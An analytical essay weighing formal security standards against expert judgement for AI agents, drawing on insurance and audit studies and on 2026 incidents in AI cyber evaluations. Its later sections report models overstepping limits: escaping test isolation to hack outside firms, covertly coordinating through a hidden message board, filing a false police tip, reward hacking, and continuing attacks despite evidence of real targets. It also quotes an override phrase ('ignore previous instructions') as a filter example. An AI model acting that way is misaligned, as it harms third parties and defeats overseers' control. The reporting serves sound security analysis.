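Limiting an agent's privileges outside the model is predictable because it does not depend on how a particular attack works, whereas a list of forbidden phrases does. Many other requirements for the email agent differ in the same way. The lifetimes in this table are rough judgements because nobody has tracked AI security requirements long enough to measure how long they last.

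| Requirement | Likely useful life | What will need revising |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access its task needs. | Decades | The permissions, whenever the task changes |
| Keep a log that the agent cannot alter. | Decades | What to record, as the agent gains new tools |
| Isolate the agent from systems it does not need. | Decades | The barriers, as agents find gaps in them |
| Give the agent its own identity. | Decades | The type of credential |
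| Be able to stop the agent and revoke its access. | Decades | The list of places where it has access |
| Issue its credentials through OAuth 2.0. | Years | The protocol, once a better one is common |
| Keep its logs for 90 days. | Years | The number, if incidents take longer to surface |
| Filter a named list of prompt-injection phrases. | Months | The whole list, as attackers reword their messages |
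| Block 95% of a fixed set of test attacks. | Months | The test set, once vendors have tuned their products to it |
| Use specified settings for a named model. | Until the next model | Everything |

The first five requirements are durable and the last three are perishable. The two in the middle combine a lasting goal with a detail that will probably change. For example, many companies would have considered the 90-day rule generous before they heard how long some of this year's notifications took.

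The evidence for the durable group is mostly historical. In its August post on agent identity, NIST points out that security professionals have told people not to share credentials since passwords first appeared. The means of protecting credentials have changed repeatedly, but each improvement served the same goal of limiting what a thief could gain from a stolen one. Many services once relied on a fixed key that worked for anyone who copied it. Newer systems issue tokens that expire and cover only certain actions. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also makes the holder prove that it has a matching secret key, so a stolen token alone is useless.

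A security rule's details can change while its goal stays the same. FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, launched a new set of rules on 24 June 2026. One requires providers to write a report after each incident and keep applying the lessons. Less than four months later, on 13 October, FedRAMP's *Incident Response* (2026) recorded a change to the list of detailed NIST controls linked to that rule. The change log mentions no change to the goal. The correction may have been only tidying, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the controls themselves go out of date, but FedRAMP could make it without asking providers to adopt a new goal.

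Requirements that are likely to go out of date do so especially fast in security, because attackers can study a defence and change their methods to beat it. Attackers who adapt in this way have often defeated defences that passed fixed tests.

It helps to ask whether a new requirement would still make sense if the vendor replaced the model, and whether it would still protect the company if an attacker had read it. "Keep the agent away from the payroll system" passes both tests. "Reject messages that contain the words 'ignore previous instructions'" may pass the first but fails the second, because an attacker who had read it could reword the message.

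Durable requirements can give false comfort unless somebody keeps reinterpreting them. Isolation will probably matter for as long as people use agents, but a barrier that held last year may not hold against a more capable agent, which is why the October practices call for testing controls before relying on them. Least privilege also needs more frequent attention than it did for older software, because agents are so persistent that permissions that looked safe at the start of a task may prove too broad halfway through.

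### Which requirements suit which approach

How long a security requirement stays useful depends more on what it refers to than on how precise it is. "The agent has its own account, which no person uses" is an exact rule that an auditor can check in minutes, and it should outlast several generations of models. "Follow current best practice for prompting the model safely" is much vaguer, yet its meaning could change every few months.

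The choice between principles and formal standards is best made separately for each requirement, with a larger place for standards than their critics usually allow. Separate identities for agents, protected logs, limited access and a working way to stop an agent all belong in a standard. The slow process does less harm here, because a sound requirement on logs will still be sound after four years of drafting. The delay does leave buyers without a common test, most clearly for agent identity. NIST's tenets already describe goals that should last, and a company can put several of them into its contracts while it waits for a standard.

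Numbers and named protocols should go in a document that is quick to change, such as the implementation guide that ETSI publishes alongside its standard. The document's owner should set a date for reviewing each number and protocol. The retention period for logs could then change from 90 to 180 days without anyone reopening the requirement to keep them.

The case for principles and expert judgement is strongest for filters, test sets and model settings. A company may find a phrase filter useful this month, and its security team should be free to install and remove one within the same week. For now, principles and expert judgement are also the better way to decide whether an agent's behaviour in testing is safe enough to continue. The three agencies left that decision to senior leadership, and nobody yet has a durable rule that could replace their judgement.

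## Whether complying with a standard makes a system more secure

Putting protected logs and limited access into a standard is worthwhile only if complying companies suffer fewer or smaller breaches as a result. Compliance does not guarantee this. In September 2013 auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. Two months later Target suffered a massive data breach (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, *Compliance Cautions*, 2020). This single case is weak evidence about whether compliance helps, because a good standard could prevent most breaches and still miss this one.

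A certificate indicates better security only if the company does what the standard requires and doing so stops attacks. Most studies test only one of these conditions. Nearly all of them concern ordinary networks and websites, because standards for AI security are too new to have much of a track record.

### Insurance and breach data on individual controls

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, that compared the security measures of real organisations with outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware attacks or infected devices. The studies measured things too differently for the reviewers to pool the results, so they looked for controls that consistently ranked high across studies. The two they found were installing security patches quickly and reducing the *attack surface*, the parts of a system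 that an outsider can reach, for example by closing unused network ports.

In one of these studies, from 2023, the insurance broker Marsh linked organisations' questionnaire answers to their claims. In these selected results, a score of 2 means that organisations with the control were half as likely to make a claim as those without it.

| Control | Score |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down whatever a system does not need) | 5.58 |
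| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

The two highest-scoring measures are much like those that protect the email agent: removing access it does not need and controlling its privileges. This is encouraging, but the data predate most companies' use of AI agents.

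Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, ranked last among the 11 controls that Marsh tested. Yet in a Microsoft study it cut the risk of someone taking over an individual account by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies lose much of the benefit when they introduce it unevenly. A company that protects 95 accounts and forgets five can tell its insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication, but an attacker can still get in through any of the five. Another explanation they suggest is that the organisations in Marsh's data face attackers who can get around it.

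Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one, and they doubt that making specific controls compulsory would reduce risk. They argue that a rule to install every patch within a fixed number of days would waste effort, because attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities. They prefer public services such as CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using. They seem too sceptical of rules, because a rule can refer to the catalogue. In 2021, for example, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the listed vulnerabilities by set dates.

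A security standard helps less when a team has no time to follow it. In *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management*, Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2026) reviewed 57 studies of practitioners and found that limited time, limited expertise and uncertainty about who was responsible were among the most persistent obstacles. Even if a standard requires a company to name someone responsible, it cannot give that person more time.

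The review's best evidence for a baseline as a whole is a survey of Israeli firms. Having six easy controls, including a strong password policy and up-to-date software, was associated with a drop from 80% to 42% in the share of firms reporting a cyberattack in the past year. A short list like this may be more useful than a long catalogue. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how Indiana University's cybersecurity centre, CACR, designed an assessment for the state's local governments. The centre decided that it could not reasonably adopt any existing standard whole, so it looked for a "doable" set of controls supported by evidence.

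Most of these results are correlations. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does nothing obvious to help a company recover its files, so it was probably a sign of a company that also did other things well. Bias can also make security look less effective than it is. Financial firms invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships in this field lead to spurious results.

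The control review uses data from the cyber insurer Coalition, to which both its authors have ties, alongside other companies' figures. The review acknowledges that industry studies lack ordinary peer review and often omit details of their methods. Somewhat reassuringly, the best-supported advice is to do routine maintenance, which is hard to sell as a product.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

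The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations against five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and software updates. The NCSC chose them to stop attackers who use publicly known tools over the internet. It considered many other controls, but each one would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

Organisations certified under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, according to the NCSC, which got the figure from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The figure does not prove that the scheme works, because careful firms are more likely to seek certification. In a speech the UK government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said "we can now prove" the scheme's effectiveness.

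Suppose there are 5,000 careful firms, 1% of which make a claim each year, and 5,000 careless firms, 10% of which do. Most of the careful firms get certified and most of the careless ones do not, but the certificate itself has no effect on security.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 4,000 | 500 | 90 | 2.0% |
| Not certified | 1,000 | 4,500 | 460 | 8.4% |

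In this example, certified firms are 76% less likely to claim even though certification did not reduce their risk. But for selection alone to explain the full 92% difference, careful firms would have to claim less than a twelfth as often as careless ones, even if every careful firm were certified and no careless firm were. That gap is wider than any in Marsh's ranking, so the scheme probably prevents some claims.

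Other differences between the groups could also enlarge the figure. According to IASME's *What are the benefits of Cyber Essentials*, only UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million can take the free insurance. Woods and Seymour cite a study in which revenue was the best predictor of claims, so if the uncertified group includes larger firms, part of the gap is due to size. A firm may also forget that it has a free policy and never claim on it.

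An insurer can reasonably use the 92% figure to set prices, because it only needs to know which customers are safer. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know how much certification itself improves security. It could offer free help with certification to randomly chosen firms and compare their later breaches with those of firms that weren't offered help. Surveys of confidence are a poor substitute, because a firm can feel prepared without being more secure. A security executive quoted by SC Media UK, for example, praised the scheme because accredited businesses feel more prepared.

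A second favourable result comes from a study that Woods and Seymour criticise. The study used four invented company networks and 200 real vulnerabilities drawn at random, of which 137 could have affected at least one company. The Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. The calculation assumed that every company installed its patches on time, and real attackers do not choose vulnerabilities at random.

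The UK government claims on its *Cyber Essentials scheme* page that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". The NCSC chose the controls with a much narrower set of attacks in mind, so a buyer should not treat the certificate as evidence that a system resists prompt injection.

### What a payment-card certificate proves

Online shops that take card payments usually have to pass a remote security scan every three months. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested how well a pass indicates that a shop is secure. They built a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which an outside scanner could in principle detect, and ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the card industry's standards council. After each scan they fixed only what the company required, then repeated the scan until the shop passed.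 Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they used the same scanning system.

| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified the shop while it could still send login details without encryption. None found either of the two planted SQL injection flaws, a type of flaw that developers have known how to prevent for decades. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, but only two required a fix, although the industry's guidelines call for automatic failure.

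Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 live shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. These flaws varied in severity. The most common, on 63% of sites, was not checking whether anyone had tampered with scripts loaded from other companies. More serious problems were rarer, with 14% of sites sending sensitive information unencrypted and 9% running a vulnerable version of a remote-access program.

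The researchers assumed these sites had passed a scan because banks require one, but could not confirm this. They did not test on-site audits, which most small merchants never undergo. They also had no comparison group of shops outside the scheme, so the sites might have been even less secure without the scheme.

The results reflect problems with the checking more than with the standard. PCI DSS already required shops to fix most of the planted flaws, but the scanners either missed them or let them through. A stricter standard would not have helped without better scanners. Someone buying a certified email agent should therefore ask which attacks the assessor tried and whether the vendor had to fix everything the assessor found.

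### What stays insecure under perfect compliance

Stevens and colleagues examined which security problems would remain if every organisation followed a standard exactly. Six researchers audited three US standards, covering federal tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, and found 148 such problems. Four outside experts assessed 49 of these and confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three.

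The tax rules, for example, explained how to restore a system from backups after a break-in but did not require anyone to check the backups first. If the attacker had been inside the system when the backup was made, a technician who followed the procedure would let them back in.

A literal reading of such documents seems fair because all four experts had seen auditors use them as checklists, even though NIST insists that nobody should. New York City's cybersecurity agency had just been through a line-by-line audit by three inspectors, after about four months of preparation.

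The study is also limited because the experts saw only 49 of the 148 problems, and the researchers prioritised the most serious ones when choosing which to show. The researchers did not count breaches or the attacks that the standards had prevented. An organisation could have all 148 problems and still be much safer than it was before it complied.

Of the 81 problems in the tax rules, 41 involved missing instructions or ambiguous wording. For instance, the rules called for a review after any "significant change" but did not define "significant" or assign anyone to do the review. A critic can cite this as proof that standards leave gaps, but a supporter can fairly answer that the remedy is a more precise standard.

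Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, applied much the same method to three AI documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. They found 136 concerns. None of the three documents is a security standard. The researchers accept that the documents may serve their original purposes well, but object to organisations using them as security guides.

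The study partly blames principle-based wording, such as "appropriate" technical measures or "acceptable limits", and recommends more prescriptive controls. It is therefore evidence against treating general AI governance as security, and against using broad principles without specific requirements to support them.

The paper's percentages deserve little weight. It claims that the documents leave between 69% and 80% of the high-risk concerns or identified risks unaddressed, but it defines this "gap" as the share of the concerns it found that were rated high or extremely high. A document with one serious flaw and no minor ones would therefore score 100%. Applying the definition to the paper's own counts for each document gives 61% to 63%, and the paper reports two different values for NIST's framework. It is also a preprint. Its examples of vague wording are more useful.

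Practitioners have doubts about existing standards too. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Three said that ISO standards were no longer enough and that AI systems needed real-time, technology-based assessment. Some criticized ISO/IEC 27001 audits because the auditor would discuss problems with the company before writing anything official.

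The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and asked about trustworthy AI in general, so these opinions cannot show whether certified companies have more breaches. Eleven of the 15 also complained about a lack of AI-specific standards. Most of them seem to want better standards because they are dissatisfied with the current ones.

### How compliance and security come apart

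A *stale requirement*, such as one for an outdated phrase filter, still costs money after it has stopped protecting anyone. A requirement may be stale if staff maintain a control for the auditor but nobody can name a current attack it would stop. Supporters of standards reply that a committee can correct a text once for everyone who uses it. The card industry changed one requirement after Stevens and colleagues reported their findings. But they found no clearly defined process for reporting such problems, so a company that notices a stale requirement may have nobody to tell.

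A *harmful requirement* leaves a company worse off than if it had ignored the standard. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would soon stop working. People coped by making small, predictable changes or keeping the new password written down near their desks. NIST reversed its advice in 2017 and told organisations to require a change only when there was evidence of compromise. The 2016 tax rules that Stevens and colleagues audited still required regular changes, so agencies had to follow the worse practice even if they knew better.

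Workarounds are the usual warning sign that a requirement may be causing the problem it was meant to prevent. For example, employees may keep passwords on sticky notes, or approve an email agent's requests without reading them. Defenders of standards can rightly point out that experts commonly recommended forced password changes for years, so companies without a written standard made the same mistake. But the mandate made it harder for an individual agency to drop the practice.

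*Narrow audit scope* lets a company protect the systems an auditor will examine and neglect the ones next to them. The version of PCI DSS that Stevens and colleagues audited applied only to the part of a network that held card data. An attacker could break into a neglected system nearby and reach the card data from there. Rahaman and colleagues attribute Target's loss of 40 million card records to insecure practices within its internal networks. The warning sign for the email agent would be a certificate that covers the mail server but not the agent that reads from it.

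Supporters reply that narrowing the scope can itself improve security. A company that moves its card data into one isolated area reduces its attack surface, which is among the measures best supported by the insurance data. This works only if the isolation is real, so the auditor should test it. A scheme can also reward wider coverage, as Cyber Essentials does by offering free insurance only to firms that certify the whole organisation.

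*Box-ticking* means doing whatever produces the right evidence for an audit. Some organisations do their compliance tasks just before an inspection, then neglect them until the next one. Participants in the interviews by McCormack and colleagues said that staff bonuses often depended on goals such as certification. Such bonuses reward staff for a pass, however the company gets it. An auditor should be suspicious if every access review dates from the same week, or if no one lost access in a year of reviews.

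The usual reply is that even a hurried review closes some forgotten accounts, and that without an audit there might be no review. This is plausible for old accounts but less persuasive for the email agent, whose permissions could change several times between annual reviews.

When a company treats a security baseline as a ceiling, it does only what the standard requires, because nobody rewards it for doing more. The law can strengthen this habit. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Once a business qualifies for the shield, further spending on security may bring it no extra legal protection. The warning sign is a manager who rejects a cheap, useful safeguard because the standard does not require it.

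Supporters of standards can argue convincingly that a company that stops at the baseline might otherwise have stopped well below it, and that many organisations go further. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) studies organisations that add their own measures where they see gaps in compulsory programmes. In New York City, a board that reviewed every change to the city's systems and an automatic alert for new devices removed some of the problems in the tax rules. But the city also had a full-time compliance team, and a small firm is much more likely to do only what its customers or the law demand.

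If a standard leads thousands of companies to buy the same gateway for their AI agents, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can use the flaw against all of them. Woods and Seymour's review links particular security products to higher risk. Organisations with exposed devices from Fortinet, a supplier of virtual private networks, were three times as likely to make an insurance claim, and those running software from its competitor PulseSecure were 2.6 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack. These figures don't show that the products caused the attacks, or that a standard had led anyone to buy them.

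The same problem can affect assessors. Merchants who used Scanner 1 or Scanner 4 had a choice of supplier and price, but both scanners would have missed the same flaws. A buyer should therefore check whether apparently different products share components. For example, two email agents may rely on the same model and filter.

Supporters reply that a standard can set a goal without requiring a particular product. They can also argue that a shared defence is often better than anything a small company could run alone. In one insurer's data, 0.07% of firms using Google's cloud email made a claim, compared with 0.19% of those running their own Microsoft Exchange servers. Still, figures like these mostly reflect frequent, separate incidents, and a shared service could have an excellent record for years and then expose all its customers in a single week.

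## Whether expert judgement holds up under pressure

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the testing company Irregular to measure how well their models could break into computers. In the summer of 2026, all four learned that models in these tests had reached the open internet and entered real organisations' systems.

These developers are a good test of expert judgement. They employ many of the leading specialists, and they decide much of their own security because few standards cover what they do. They are also competing to release products quickly, so their experts work under heavy commercial pressure.

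### Incidents in training and testing

Most of the tests were *capture the flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers run them without the safeguards in released products to find out what the model itself can do. Without those safeguards, security depends almost entirely on isolating the test environment.

| Developer and date (2026) | Safeguard believed to be in place | What was wrong | Time to discovery |
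|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | No internet access | A misconfiguration left the internet open | About seven months |
| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | No internet access | The same misconfiguration | About three months for the earliest |
| Google, May | No internet access | Someone left the internet open, and the fictional target had a real company's name | At least two months |
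| OpenAI, July (Hugging Face) | An isolated environment that OpenAI had tested | A service inside it had unknown flaws, and key monitors were not running | Nine days from the break-in, though staff saw signs in May |
| Anthropic, 18 July (false police tip) | Written limits on what the model could do on websites | The limits did not mention submitting forms | 72 days |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular (disclosed 4 August) | No internet access | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Unclear |
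| Meta, test by Irregular (disclosed 5 August) | No internet access | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Unclear; Irregular told Meta |

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents ran their own code on 41 production servers at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud. The false police tip did the least damage. An Anthropic model that was practising tasks on random web pages claimed to have information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the police website flagged the message as spam.

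The table is incomplete. A TechRadar writer's own tally puts the total for the four developers at over 80. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions another case, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose it until Reuters did.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three break-ins. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had detected the intrusion. Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It searched 141,006 test runs and still missed the January incident, which it reported in September. Irregular alerted Google after the same OpenAI announcement. A routine rule, such as "search the test records every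 month", might have uncovered the January break-in before spring.

### Whether a written control would have caught the faults

Standards have covered open internet connections for years. The moderate baseline of SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue, requires a system to refuse network traffic by default and allow only approved exceptions. The developers thought their test environments already worked this way, so adopting the requirement without testing it would have changed nothing. Somebody had to try the connection from inside, a check Anthropic now lists among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. An auditor might also have missed the fault, because the environments belonged to an outside supplier and could easily have fallen outside the scope of the audit.

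At Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. A little-known standard from 1999 deals with part of this problem. In it, the Internet Engineering Task Force reserved certain web addresses, such as those ending in ".test", so that nobody could mistake a test for the real thing. Testers may avoid these addresses because they look artificial, and a reserved address would not stop a model from searching the web for the company's name. But someone could have checked before the test whether the name was already in use.

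The Hugging Face breach is harder to attribute to a missing control, because no standard can list a flaw that nobody has discovered. Standards also did not prepare OpenAI for agents that were supposed to work separately but left one another messages and divided up the work. SP 800-53 has a control on covert channels (hidden routes for passing information), but none of NIST's baselines includes it. Ordinary monitoring would have helped, however. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the system the company now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

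An Anthropic model's false tip to police about an unsolved Philadelphia murder exposed a gap in a written rule. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or sign in to accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or send destructive content, but had allowed it to fill in forms. No AI security standard covered this situation, but Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults did. Under that principle, Anthropic could have let the model read pages and required approval for everything else.

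Five of the table's seven rows involve the same basic fault, which a well-run audit should find, and this supports the case for standards. The worst breach supports the case for judgement, because it involved behaviour that no standard described. The incidents show that isolation needs an exact requirement and a test before every run. But no comparable developer worked under formal standards, so the incidents do not show that developers would have done better that way. What to do about agents that collaborate in secret is still a question for experts, who have not settled it. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security advisers complain that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

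### Experts who overlook the same thing

OpenAI and Anthropic had both invested heavily in monitoring but neglected tests. OpenAI concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". At least one of its models broke into an outside organisation in April.

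Experts who thought mainly about thieves understandably gave the test environment a low priority, because it was full of invented companies and held nothing worth stealing. But the danger came from the model running inside it, which had fewer safeguards than any customer's version.

Experts at rival companies can share blind spots because they read the same research, move between the same few employers and hire the same testers, so a second opinion from one of them may add little. The warning sign is that everyone rates an area as low risk but nobody can name a test that supports the rating. A network engineer with no background in AI might have asked sooner whether the test machines could reach the internet.

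Irregular's position is awkward because its co-founders helped write the July agenda that called for measurable AI security standards. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta blamed the company for the misconfiguration, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two sides. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side, and it is preparing a paper on how to run such tests securely. The experience may improve its advice, but a buyer should still ask somebody else to check it.

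### Warnings that staff explained away

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the service that hosted the board. The leaders of the response did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. Security staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, but tests resumed and the agents had a new board within days.

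Each decision is easier to understand on its own. The models were taking a hacking test, so suspicious activity was normal, and an outage looks like an engineering problem. Only someone who knew about all three events could see the pattern.

*Unrecorded reasoning* makes such patterns hard to see. OpenAI has not published what its staff wrote down in June, but whatever they recorded did not reach the people who needed it in July. A useful record would have included the reason for continuing the test and the conditions for stopping it, such as the agents contacting each other again. A manager should worry when nobody can explain why a colleague closed an earlier alert, or when staff keep closing the same alert without new evidence. Anthropic found a related problem in its training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms. It is now tightening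 the criteria for dismissing a warning.

OpenAI responded with a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Experts still decide whether an alert is false, but staff now have to justify continuing a test rather than stopping it, so a tired engineer no longer has to argue for an expensive interruption.

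Experts can also misjudge an incident after it happens. In July, Anthropic attributed break-ins by its models mainly to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed the internet was a simulation. By September, its researchers had rerun parts of the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. When the researchers changed the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards completing its task, and conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

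The July explanation was also more convenient for Anthropic, since an open connection is easier to fix than a reckless model. The company attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly, and it deserves credit for publicly correcting it within six weeks. But when researchers tested one of Anthropic's new monitors on the case, the monitor made much the same mistake, concluding from the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

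Outside experts can correct such errors only if they see the relevant decisions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers most of the attack on Hugging Face but none of the May and June decisions that allowed testing to continue.

### Decisions that were faster than any standard

Experts also acted faster than any standards committee could. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review first found suspicious records. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. The company said it had "incurred great cost", and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for its investigation alone had probably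 cost between $4 million and $15 million.

By the end of August, Anthropic had also written practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every test.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- State in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed.
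- Monitor the model continuously, and end the run if it goes outside those limits.

Anthropic's experts took about a month to produce their requirements, compared with four years for ISO/IEC 27090, and the requirements came out well before the US agencies' October practices. The experts used their freedom to write quite precise requirements that an outsider could largely check, which supports the view that judgement and standards work best in sequence.

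These measures all followed a public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of whether experts will act before anyone gets hurt. Two earlier decisions, which nobody outside the company had asked for, are better evidence. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after it noticed signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month because staff were producing them faster than reviewers could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them.

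In the clearest case, OpenAI in September shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. No standard specifies how reliable a model has to be in this respect, so a company that waited for one would have had no reason to hold the model back.

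However, the same experts decide when a pause ends. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after further incidents. The second pause was probably right, but it suggests that OpenAI had resumed some work too early.

### Commitments that a company can rewrite

A company can try to protect its future judgement from commercial pressure by making promises in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the best-known attempt. It links the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities. One level of safeguards, ASL-3, includes a security standard for protecting model weights. The company writes, interprets and amends the policy itself.

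In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, about a week before it first announced ASL-3 protections for a model. The earlier version covered theft by employees in general, but the new one excluded "sophisticated insiders", including people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The standard had already excluded state hackers who specifically target the company, and Anthropic now put these insiders in a similar category. That is a reasonable technical view, because it is very hard to stop theft by someone who needs the weights for work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

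In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. It promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

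Critics saw this as the end of voluntary pauses. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without firm thresholds, danger might rise gradually with no single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic did pause some of its work that summer without the old pledge, but it chose the length and scope of those pauses itself. The pledge was supposed to apply even when the company wanted to continue.

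*Drift under commercial pressure* usually happens through a series of exceptions, without anyone deciding to abandon security. Each exception has a respectable reason, and all of them make the product easier to release. The most useful warning sign is a requirement that changes shortly before the company would have had to meet it. It also helps to count how many past changes made the requirements stricter and how many made them looser.

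Disclosure decisions can drift in the same way. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google learned in late July that its model Gemini had entered three companies' systems, but said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google had decided that disclosure was not required because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. It had told the three companies and the federal authorities. But other developers could have learned from the case, and Google had good commercial reasons to keep it quiet. If a rule set a deadline for disclosure, the decision would no longer rest with the company that had the most to lose from publicity.

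### Principles in British finance before 2008

Financial regulators tried a similar approach long before AI developers did. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) gave firms 11 broad principles, one of which was to maintain "adequate financial resources". It also had many detailed rules, but in the years before the financial crisis it promoted a shift towards principles and expected senior managers to work out how to meet them.

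The bank Northern Rock raised much of the money for its long-term mortgages through short-term borrowing from investors. When investors stopped lending in August 2007, the bank could not replace the money, and a month later customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The principle on financial resources was sound, but neither the bank nor its supervisors had applied it seriously enough to the possibility that investors might stop lending. In March 2008 the FSA's internal auditors found that too few staff had worked on supervising the bank and that managers had not properly reviewed their work.

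Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, analysed principles-based regulation in a 2008 article, "Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation". She identified seven paradoxes, several of which apply directly to security:

- *Interpretation.* Principles are general, but people may come to read them as precisely as rules. The regulator's guidance and past decisions can build up into a second rulebook, much as the NCSC ended up writing detailed claims.
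- *Compliance.* Principles allow firms to find their own methods, but nervous firms may copy one another or do whatever seems safest. Security teams that all buy the same gateway are behaving in this way.
- *Enforcement.* Without enforcement, firms ignore the principles. With too much of it, they fear punishment for an honest misreading and demand exact rules.
- *Trust.* Principles can build trust between a regulator and firms, but they work only if there is already a good deal of trust.

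The other three concern communication, firms' internal controls and ethics. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, was blunter about the problem of trust in 2009, when he said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles."

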